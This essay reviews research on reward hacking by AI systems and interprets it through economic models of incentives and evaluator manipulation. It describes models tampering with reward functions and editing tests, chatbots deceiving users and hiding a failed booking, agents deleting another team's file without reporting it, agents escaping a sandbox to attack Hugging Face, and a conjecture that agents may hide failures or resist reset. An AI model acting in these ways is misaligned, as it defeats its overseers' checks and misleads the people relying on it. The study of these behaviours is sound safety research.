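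*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that some models did rewrite their reward function. This was reward function tampering in the strict sense, but it happened in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless. The review warns that an artificial series of tasks like this may never arise naturally. The experiment is good evidence that a model can go from flattery to tampering, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training would have this effect.

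Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to answer that objection for rater manipulation by using more ordinary rewards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of chatbots. For programming, the model earned a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the human raters, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

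The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. For each task, they judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
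|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | rose by 18.3 points |

After training, raters approved more outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the specialised reward model, raters' judgments were less accurate than chance. The models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

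During training, the reward came from reward models and simple tests, not from these raters, but the habits the models learned also misled the raters. The experiment therefore shows that rater manipulation can be a side effect of gaming a substitute for human judgement. Raters with unlimited time would probably make fewer mistakes, but developers also tend to rely on people who have to work quickly.

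In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot using feedback from its users as the reward. Another language model simulated the users. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations and trained the chatbot towards replies that earned a thumbs up and away from those that earned a thumbs down. They used about 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

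1. Users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
2. Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking or to talk them out of the trip.
3. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and would rate later replies more highly if they tried it and had a good experience. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
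4. Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original chatbot had received safety training and behaved well in almost every case. In the booking setting, the chatbot corrupted the information that users based their ratings on. The advice setting comes closest to feedback tampering, because the chatbot changed what users did and felt before they gave their next rating. In the first and last settings, it mostly exploited preferences that users already had.

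Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. They described some users of the first chatbot as gullible or dependent on it and others as independent. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these vulnerable users made up just 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change.

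Simulated users can't show how many real people would reward such replies, and Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. But the 2 per cent result means that the behaviour could develop even if very few people rewarded it.

### Gamed tests and edited tests

Most later experiments study agents that write code or use other software, and an automated test often decides whether these agents have succeeded. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents programming tasks in which an agent can easily hard-code the answers to the tests or edit the test files. To detect cheating, the study used extra hidden tests, a language model that judged the agent's work, and a check for edited test files. The judge was very effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added little. Software can easily detect a changed file, but deciding whether code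 is a legitimate solution or a disguised list of answers may take judgement.

*The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) describes a finding by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic that reward hacking can develop into sabotage and deceit. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published related research in August 2026. In that research, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Cheating on a test may therefore lead to harm well beyond the task the test was meant to check.

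*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a clear case of reward function tampering. The researchers trained a language model to write code and gave it permission to change the program that scored it. Without being told to cheat, the model replaced the real checks with ones that every solution would pass. The researchers had deliberately made this possible in order to study it, so the result doesn't show how often such tampering occurs when developers block the model's access to the scoring program.

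*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses gridworlds adapted for language models from a collection that includes a version of rocks and diamonds. It concludes that reward hacking results from having capable models optimise imperfect measures, rather than from particular training choices.

Cheating can also be common without much tampering. In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis gave 23 cybersecurity tasks to 22 models under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Many found published solutions on the internet or read answers stored in the testing system.

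NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have. Looking up an answer is usually gaming, because it changes neither the scoring rule nor the evidence the rule is applied to. Kouremetis's strictest instructions listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the testing system.

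### What researchers count as cheating

Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers differ on what they count. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts any action that goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to look for such actions and treats its rates as lower bounds, since the model may miss some.

An unclear rule can also make a model look more dishonest than it is. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a task would measure its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the program in its final reports. When Hoang added a definition that required the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra didn't use the program in any of the next five games and lost them all. Five games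 is a small sample, and the failure to mention the program still looks suspicious, but the model may well have thought that using it was allowed.

Ambiguity cannot explain every case. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader. They also sometimes cheat even though their reasoning mentions an instruction not to.

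Agents can learn to cheat from each other as well as from training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told some of them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated.

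Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. Of the agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when moved to a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid compared agents that had been shown different things, so this is strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. The cheats were ways to pass an automated check, not necessarily by altering it.

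### Cheating rates in December 2026

The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's rates with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
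|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal lists three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Only the first is reward tampering in the strict sense. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This was harmful, but the agent did not tamper with the scorer. The overall rate, 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, combines all three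 kinds, so it is not a rate of reward tampering.

Small differences in the table mean little because the confidence intervals can be wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Some of the most capable models available cheat very rarely in these scenarios, which weakens the claim that capable models will inevitably exploit imperfect measures, although they might cheat more in situations unlike those in the test. A low cheating rate also does not rule out flattery, because Gray Swan tests sycophancy in a separate benchmark.

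A serious attempt at tampering took place in July 2026. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Feeding the scorer false evidence would be input tampering, even if its code stayed the same.

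Reports from ordinary users give a rough idea of what people notice outside such tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, with 328 under sycophancy, 217 under reward hacking and 45 under test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show how often these behaviors occur, because the collection leaves out the times an agent behaved well. They may also understate rater manipulation in particular, because users can find and report an edited test but usually don't know when an agent has successfully misled them.

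## How far the economic models carry over to trained AI systems

The economists' results about employees depend on assumptions about what agents want, what they give up to manipulate evaluations, and what evaluators know. Only some of these assumptions hold for an AI system trained on rewards, so a result carries over only if its own assumptions are among them.

### Matching the parts

The signal equation, y = θ + a + m + ε, describes a trained system reasonably well.

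| Part of the model | Human employee | Trained AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (θ) | Lasting skill | What the system can do with its current parameters |
| Productive effort (a) | Time and attention given to the work | Computation and text given to the task |
| Manipulation (m) | Faked results, flattery | Stored test answers, misleading claims, edited tests |
| Noise (ε) | Luck | Which tasks, tests and raters happen to come up |
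| Evaluator | A manager or the job market | Tests, human raters or a reward model |
| Wage | Money, based on what employers believe | Reward, which changes the system's parameters |

The wage is the part of the economic models that carries over least well to trained AI systems. An employee receives money and can spend it, but reward goes to the training algorithm, and the system may never receive it as an input. The employers in Holmström's model also estimate a worker's lasting trait and pay for it later, while a reward model scores one output at a time.

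*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies agency theory at a later stage, when a company adopts a model that someone else has trained. The company can't see what the model has learned, so it screens candidate models with benchmarks and reads their model cards (documents that describe a model). After adoption, it monitors the outputs. The developer usually writes the model card and wants future customers, so career concerns may describe the developer better than the model at this stage.

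### Whether the system wants a high score

Employees in the economic models want approval because it brings them money or promotion. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce systems that mainly want reward. Turner counts an agent as mainly wanting reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

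Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened decisions aimed at the button. A robot whose goal is tidying might even avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to stop tidying.

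Turner argues that selecting systems for getting reward need not produce systems that aim at reward, just as evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without giving them that aim. Training also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours robots that seek red objects as strongly as robots that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they assume far more exploration than a real system could survive. In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that includes some widely used ones.

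In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, disagreed. He expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will get more reward by choosing whatever it predicts will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select the first approach. Lukas Finnveden added that it matters how often the two approaches lead to different actions. If they differed only when the system could seize control of its reward, training might well produce a system that aims to complete the task. But a system trained on human feedback can almost always score slightly better by working out what the rater will like. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern also objected that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

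The dispute over whether trained systems want reward matters less for ordinary gaming than for tampering. If code that returns stored test answers earns reward, training will strengthen that habit whatever the system wants. The economic models can describe this because they only need the system to behave as if it wanted a high score. What the system wants matters more when it meets an unfamiliar opportunity, such as access to its own scoring program. An agent that wants reward would use the access, while one that has only learned rewarded habits might ignore it.

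The timing differs too. An employee who notices a profitable trick can use it immediately, but a system without foresight has to try it by chance before training can reinforce it. The economic models are therefore better at predicting where training will end up than how quickly it will get there.

Some AI systems seem to have the foresight that the economic models require. In the coding experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), two language models read another model's reasoning and scored how well it predicted what the tests would accept and whether it described a workable exploit. Models cheated visibly only if direct probing also showed that they could reason about the evaluator in this way, and both the cheating and this ability appeared only above a certain model size. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that training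 on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a system to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Being able to predict an evaluator's response doesn't mean that a system wants its approval, but it does mean that the system no longer has to find each trick by accident.

### Whether manipulation takes effort away from useful work

In all the economic models, manipulation means giving something up. Stein's managers lose future earnings, and candidates for promotion lose hours they could have spent producing. These losses limit how much they manipulate, and are also a large part of the harm.

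The same is true of an AI agent that spends a limited number of steps looking for a flaw in its tests. But returning stored answers can take less work than solving the problem, and adopting a confident tone takes almost none. When manipulation takes no effort, the economists' condition that marginal cost equals marginal gain no longer limits it. How much the system manipulates then depends on what its evaluator rewards and what its training has taught it to do.

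Developers often add an artificial cost. As *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out, the usual form of training from human feedback maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from its starting point, and β is the price of moving. The best response to this rule multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

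Suppose the starting system flatters the user in 1 per cent of its answers, and flattery earns one more point of reward than a plain answer. If β is 1, the optimal system flatters in about 3 per cent of its answers. If β is 0.25, it flatters in about 36 per cent. A high β therefore discourages flattery, but it equally discourages any improvement that is as rare in the starting system and earns the same extra reward.

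Wasted effort may be a smaller problem in AI training than in a firm. The greater danger is that manipulation misleads the evaluator.

### Whether the evaluator allows for manipulation

This premise matters most because it determines whether manipulation misleads anyone. Suppose an evaluator believes that ability is worth 60 points on average, expects 10 points of effort and gives the signal a weight φ of 0.5. A system's ability and luck total 62 points. It puts in the expected 10 points of effort and adds 2 points of manipulation, so its score is 74.

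| | Evaluator that expects the manipulation | Evaluator that expects none |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 74 | 74 |
| Subtracted for effort and manipulation | 12 | 10 |
| Evidence about ability | 62 | 64 |
| Estimate of ability | 61 | 62 |

The evaluator that expects the manipulation reaches the same estimate as it would without any manipulation. The evaluator that does not expect it is wrong by φ × m, or 1 point.

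Employers in Holmström's equilibrium and investors in Stein's are like the first evaluator. A fixed reward model is like the second. Developers train it on outputs from before the system learned to exploit it, and its scoring doesn't change as the system does. If manipulation rises to 10 points, the error rises to 5, and a developer who watches only the score will see an improvement. Wen and colleagues found something similar with human raters, who approved more of a system's outputs after training although hardly more were correct.

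As in Stein's model, an evaluator doesn't stop manipulation by correctly discounting scores for it. Subtracting 2 points from every output's score leaves the outputs in the same order, so training continues in the same direction. The developer can use the corrected scores to see how good the system really is. To discourage manipulation, the evaluator must also recognise it in particular outputs and lower their scores.

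Unlike Stein's investors, who can never see the borrowing, developers can inspect a system's outputs, its written reasoning and often its internal activity. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to rate how strongly each response exhibits reward hacking, on a scale from 0 to 10. The judge's instructions describe the environment and include a warning not to trust the system's explanations of its own work. Such a judge is at least designed on the assumption that manipulation is possible, which a standard reward model is not.

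*IR³* (2026) comes closer to the discounting in the economic models. It estimates how much of the reward reflects real quality and how much the system earns by exploiting flaws. One of its methods trains the system on the quality part alone, which amounts to subtracting the estimated manipulation from each output's score. Another also penalises the exploitative part, so an exploitative answer can score worse than an honest one of the same quality. A third raises the penalty only when exploitation exceeds a set ceiling. These methods work only as well as the estimate that separates the two parts.

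### What retraining can restore

Developers can also have people judge the system's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on those judgements. Suppose a system adds 2, 4, 5 and 5 points of manipulation in four successive rounds. After each round, raters recognise all the manipulation, and the next reward model subtracts that amount. With φ at 0.5, the errors are half of each round's increase, or 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The reward model catches up once manipulation stops growing, whereas Stein's investors were never behind, because they predicted what managers would do from the managers' motives.

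Retraining is less effective if the raters are fooled too. If they recognise only half of the manipulation, the reward model subtracts 2.5 of the 5 points and remains wrong by 1.25. If they recognise none of it, retraining leads the reward model to score manipulation as quality. New judgements help only if the raters have more information than the old reward model had, perhaps because they have more time or can use hidden tests. Even if the correction is accurate on average, it doesn't allow fair comparisons between systems that differ in gaming ability, a problem Frankel and Kartik identified among human agents.

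*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* proposes a method for anticipating exploits without retraining the reward model. The method first trains one system, the Hacker, to find exploits and another, the Auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. When developers then train the main system, the Auditor reduces the reward for outputs that appear to exploit the reward model. Like Stein's investors, the Auditor is prepared for manipulation before the main system attempts it. It may still miss exploits unlike any the Hacker found.

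### Pay, preferences, copies and growing ability

Firms weaken bonuses partly because employees dislike risk and would otherwise demand higher pay or leave. An AI system in training receives no wage and can't quit, so developers can train it on a noisy reward without compensating it for the risk, although noise may slow its learning. With no risk aversion, Holmström's bonus formula gives α = 1, the strongest incentive it allows. But the multitask model's reason for weak incentives still applies.

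Developers can also change what a system cares about, while firms mostly have to accept their employees' preferences. If training made a system value good work for its own sake, the system would have less reason to manipulate its evaluator. But developers have to judge from the system's behaviour whether the training worked, and a system that recognises a test can manipulate that judgement too by behaving differently during the test.

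Developers can run thousands of copies of a system and average their scores, which removes much of the luck but not the manipulation that every copy has learned. An evaluator that fails to expect this manipulation becomes more confident in a wrong estimate as it collects more scores. If φ is 0.5 for a single score, it is 0.99 for the average of 99 scores with independent luck, so 2 points of unexpected manipulation make the estimate wrong by 1.98 points instead of 1.

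Career concerns fade as employers learn about an employee. A fixed reward model, however, scores every output by the same rule, so the incentive to manipulate it doesn't weaken as the system builds up a record.

In Holmström's model, ability drifts up or down at random, but AI developers deliberately make their systems more able. A more able system may find exploits that its predecessor could not, so a correction based on the predecessor is likely to be too small.

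### Unwritten rules

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare misspecified reward functions to incomplete contracts. They argue that human contracts work as well as they do because law and culture supply terms that the contracts leave out. The payroll programmer's contract need not forbid deleting a colleague's files to make the tests run faster, because the programmer knows that this is unacceptable and a court would agree.

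A reward function has no such support. If it leaves out the colleague's files, the system loses no reward by deleting them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that could fill the gaps in their instructions as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around them.

The economic models implicitly rely on people's willingness to do some work without reward. For example, Holmström and Milgrom's fixed payment for a home-repair contractor works only if the contractor will do some tasks that earn nothing extra. Developers can't assume that a trained AI system has the same willingness. Modern language models have learned a great deal about human norms from their training text, but knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that they will follow it. Some agents have cheated after noting in their reasoning that they had been told not to.

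### Effort under a fixed evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the multitask model into a theory of reward hacking. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, of which the evaluation measures only some. The system acts as if it gave each aspect this weight:

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured aspect
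- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one

Here w is the aspect's value to the principal and r is its weight in the evaluation. λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real goals, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang's distortion index is the weight the system gives the aspect, divided by w.

They assume only that the system behaves as if it maximised this weighted sum, which avoids the dispute over what trained systems want. A researcher could estimate λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation, and could test the assumption by checking whether the system's choices remain consistent as its budget and costs change.

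Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are two aspects, each with a value of 1 to the principal. The evaluation measures only the first and gives it a weight of 2. The system's weights are then 1.5 and 0.5, which are also the distortion indices. If the quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it, the system equalises the marginal gains:

1.5 / (2√e₁) = 0.5 / (2√e₂)

√e₁ is therefore three times √e₂, so e₁ is nine times e₂. The system puts 90 per cent of its effort into the measured aspect, whereas the ideal is 50 per cent. Measured quality is 34 per cent higher than under the ideal split, but total value to the principal is 11 per cent lower. If training reduced λ to 0.2, the measured aspect would get 69 per cent of the effort and the loss would fall to 2 per cent.

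Wang and Huang prove that under a fixed evaluation of this kind, every unmeasured aspect that would get some effort under both allocations gets less than the ideal amount. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the evaluation ignores some aspects completely. They justify this by saying that any evaluation is finite and so has fewer dimensions than quality does. That isn't enough, because even a single number can depend on many aspects of quality. If the score were simply the sum of the two qualities in the example, a system that maximised it would divide its effort equally.

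Developers could use the distortion index to predict manipulation from a system's incentives, much as the investors in Stein's model do. Wang and Huang suggest calculating r from the reward model and estimating w by asking experts or users. In one of their examples, flattery, the reward model may give too much weight to users' satisfaction if raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one.

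A measured aspect can get too little effort even when its index is above 1, although they state that it always gets too much. Suppose three aspects are equally valuable, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation gives the first a weight of 10, the second a weight of 1.1 and the third none. The second aspect's index is 1.05, but it gets only about 3.5 per cent of the effort, compared with an ideal 33 per cent, because the first takes nearly all of it. Developers would need to compare the indices with one another instead of checking each against 1.

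When an AI agent uses tools, each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator that can check three aspects per tool would cover at most 55 per cent of them with 10 tools and 6 per cent with 100. The share covered therefore keeps falling as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows roughly with the square of their number.

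Wang and Huang's model does not support their conclusion that reward hacking must get worse without limit. With the earlier values of λ and r and many equally important aspects, the loss is greatest, at 13 per cent, when the evaluation covers a quarter of the aspects, and falls to 2 per cent when it covers one in a hundred. The model assumes that the part of the system's behaviour not driven by evaluation already follows the principal's goals in the right proportions, so a system that is hardly measured behaves almost ideally. A system that learned to pursue only the measured aspects would behave very differently.

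### When the agent can weaken the evaluation

The discussion so far has treated the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will begin to degrade the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. They distinguish this from editing the evaluator's code. In the terms used for reward tampering, this behavior is closer to rater manipulation. Wen and colleagues saw a possible early form of it when their trained models wrote programs that were harder to read.

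The conjecture assumes that as an agent becomes more capable, an evaluation covers the same share of its work or less. This is plausible because longer, more intricate work is harder to check. The agent can also use some of its effort to reduce coverage further. Wang and Huang argue that a weak agent will put all its effort into production, where a little more effort still achieves a lot. A stronger agent has already done the most rewarding work, so beyond some level of capability, manipulation becomes the better use of its next unit of effort. Just above that level, a more capable agent might be worth less to the principal.

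They acknowledge that they haven't proved this, partly because they haven't shown that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability. A more basic gap is that the agent in their main model earns reward for each measured aspect and none for an unmeasured one, so reducing coverage could only lower its reward. The conjecture needs the extra assumption that weakening the evaluation increases the agent's reward, for instance because raters give full marks to work they can't check.

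That assumption may often be true. But the claim that capable agents will degrade their evaluations is less well established than the proven result that effort shifts under a fixed evaluation. Some of the most capable current models also rarely cheat in tests, which could mean that they are still below the threshold, that training has lowered their λ, or that there is no such threshold.

### Market prices as a restraint

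Wang and Huang consider one principal and one agent. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a whole economy of firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses some of it for productive work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent values both its firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. If it diverts an amount b, it stops when

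expected retention × marginal profit = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Marginal profit is what one more unit of useful capacity would earn. Expected retention is the share of income that firms expect to keep after a possible economy-wide disaster. ψ measures how much the agent cares about its score, and b₀ affects how quickly the benefit of diversion declines.

If agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms have less AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI services make each remaining unit of useful capacity more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also makes an economy-wide disaster more likely. A disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so the higher risk makes productive work less attractive to them.

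These two forces can produce more than one equilibrium. In Pinter's illustration, where a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, agents in equilibrium may divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. Productive work remains worthwhile when agents divert little, because the risk stays low, but heavy diversion makes disaster nearly certain, so they have little reason to stop.

In Pinter's model, firms know their agents' objectives and foresee the diversion, so nobody is misled. Diversion also uses up capacity, as manipulation does in the older models. The model's main weakness is its premise that agents value profit and respond to prices. A coding agent whose training rewards only passed tests gets the same reward however much its firm earns. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about profit if revenue pays for its computing budget, but whether it did would depend on its training.

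Pinter also allows one AI controller to direct the agents of many firms, as might happen if they all used the same provider. Because the controller takes into account how diversion affects all its firms, the resulting fall in wages encourages it to divert more, while the risk of disaster encourages it to divert less. Either effect can be larger, so central control of many copies could make the problem better or worse.

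If every firm checks its agents' work more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes productive work less profitable and partly offsets the benefit of checking. Pinter finds that firms could still improve welfare by jointly moving a little spending from AI capacity to checking.

To estimate rough magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and received 12 sets of answers. Their central estimates imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity. This low diversion was largely an input, because their answers about an economy without disasters already assumed it. In two of their more pessimistic scenarios, the chance of disaster is about 68 and 83 per cent. These figures rest on language models' guesses about a simplified economy, so they are very weak evidence about how real agents behave.

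### Reputation for long-lived agents

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) considers personal AI assistants that keep the same identity, memory and accounts for months. Su proposes giving such an agent more resources and permissions as it builds up a record of verified success. The agent would then have something to lose from poor work, as managers do in Holmström's model of career concerns.

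In Su's model, the agent chooses between high and low effort on each task. Its payoff from a task is u = wsp − c, where w is the bonus for a verified success, s the chance that the principal checks the result, p the chance of success and c the cost of effort. After a verified failure, the principal never pays a bonus again. δ is the weight the agent gives to the next task compared with the present one. When low effort pays better on a single task, Su concludes that the agent will still work hard if

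δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / u_L

where H and L stand for high and low effort.

Suppose the bonus is 20 and the principal checks half of all results. High effort costs 5 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while low effort costs 1 and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is 3 for high effort and 4 for low effort, so δ must be at least 0.25 under Su's formula.

The proof overlooks honest failures. It treats high effort as always safe and low effort as always punished. In the example, an agent that works hard still has a 10 per cent chance of a verified failure on each task, while one that doesn't has a 25 per cent chance. Low effort gains 1 now and raises the risk of losing all future bonuses by only 15 percentage points. Those future bonuses are worth 3/(1 − 0.9δ), so high effort is worthwhile only if

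1 ≤ δ × 0.15 × 3 / (1 − 0.9δ)

This requires δ to be at least 0.74, nearly three times Su's threshold. Reputation can still motivate the agent, but only if the agent gives the future much more weight.

Su's experiments provide little evidence on whether reputation works. In a computer simulation, removing the benefits of a long record changed the return on resources by only 0.1 per cent. Su explains that the simulated bonuses were already large enough to motivate the agents without those benefits.

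Su also gave 60 tasks to real language models under four conditions, while noting that "we cannot pay a language model". A prompt warning that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference. The success rate was 87 per cent with the warning and 90 per cent without it. Success on scheduling tasks rose from 60 to 100 per cent when Su used a stronger model, allowed more computation and permitted a second attempt. These changes made the assistant more capable, so the improvement is little evidence of whether an AI agent responds to incentives.

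Su warns that reputation could also create a new danger. If continued operation is valuable to an agent, a capable agent may learn to avoid being shut down. It could hide failures from its reviewers or resist being reset. Human employees have a similar motive, but an AI agent with access to email, accounts and databases might find ways to protect itself that its principal hasn't anticipated.

Su's safeguards include giving new agents little authority, checking their work through several independent channels and making resets easy. Easy resets weaken the incentive to work hard, however, because an agent that expects to be reset has less reason to care about its record. If the principal in the example reset the agent at random after 30 per cent of tasks, even a perfectly patient agent would have a δ of only 0.7, which is too low to make it work hard.

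## Restricting the evaluator's discretion

Su's reputation scheme gives the agent a reason to do good work and leaves the principal free to judge each result. Economists who study influence activities more often recommend limiting the evaluator's discretion, meaning their freedom to decide case by case after seeing the evidence. A firm can do this by fixing a rule in advance or by withholding some of the evidence from the evaluator. Both methods make lobbying and manipulation less rewarding, but they also lead to some decisions that look wrong at the time.

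### Decisions that matter mostly to employees

Employees lobby over decisions they care about, so a firm could prevent lobbying by compensating whoever loses. If an airline paid flight attendants enough extra for working unpopular routes, they wouldn't mind which routes they got, and nobody would lobby the scheduler. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that efficient employment contracts usually don't provide this compensation when changing jobs is costly.

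Suppose a year on an unpopular route is worth $3,000 less to an attendant than a year on a popular one, and finding another job would cost the attendant $10,000. If changing jobs were free, the airline would have to pay the extra $3,000 or lose the attendant. Because it costs $10,000, the attendant stays without the extra pay. When they join, attendants might not even want a contract that pays more on unpopular routes. They would rather have the money where they will value it most, and an extra dollar may be worth no more to them on an unpopular route than on a popular one. A contract that pays the same on both can then be efficient, even though attendants strongly prefer the popular route.

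If a scheduler can assign routes at will, flight attendants will spend time trying to influence the choice. Milgrom concludes that firms should limit decision makers' discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation.

For example, passengers to Rome may hardly notice which qualified attendant serves them. Suppose a scheduler's judgement would improve the service by $200 a year compared with a mechanical rule. If five attendants each spend 20 hours lobbying for the route, and an hour of their work is worth $30, the lobbying costs $3,000, so the airline should use the rule. When the airline appoints a head of safety, five candidates might each spend 200 hours lobbying, at a cost of $30,000. But if good judgement is worth $1 million more than a mechanical rule, the airline should let someone use their judgement and accept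 the lobbying.

Promotion by seniority is a common rule of this kind. It depends on when someone joined the firm, which flattery can't change. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, explains that this rule may advance less talented workers but gives everyone less reason to waste time "buttering up the boss".

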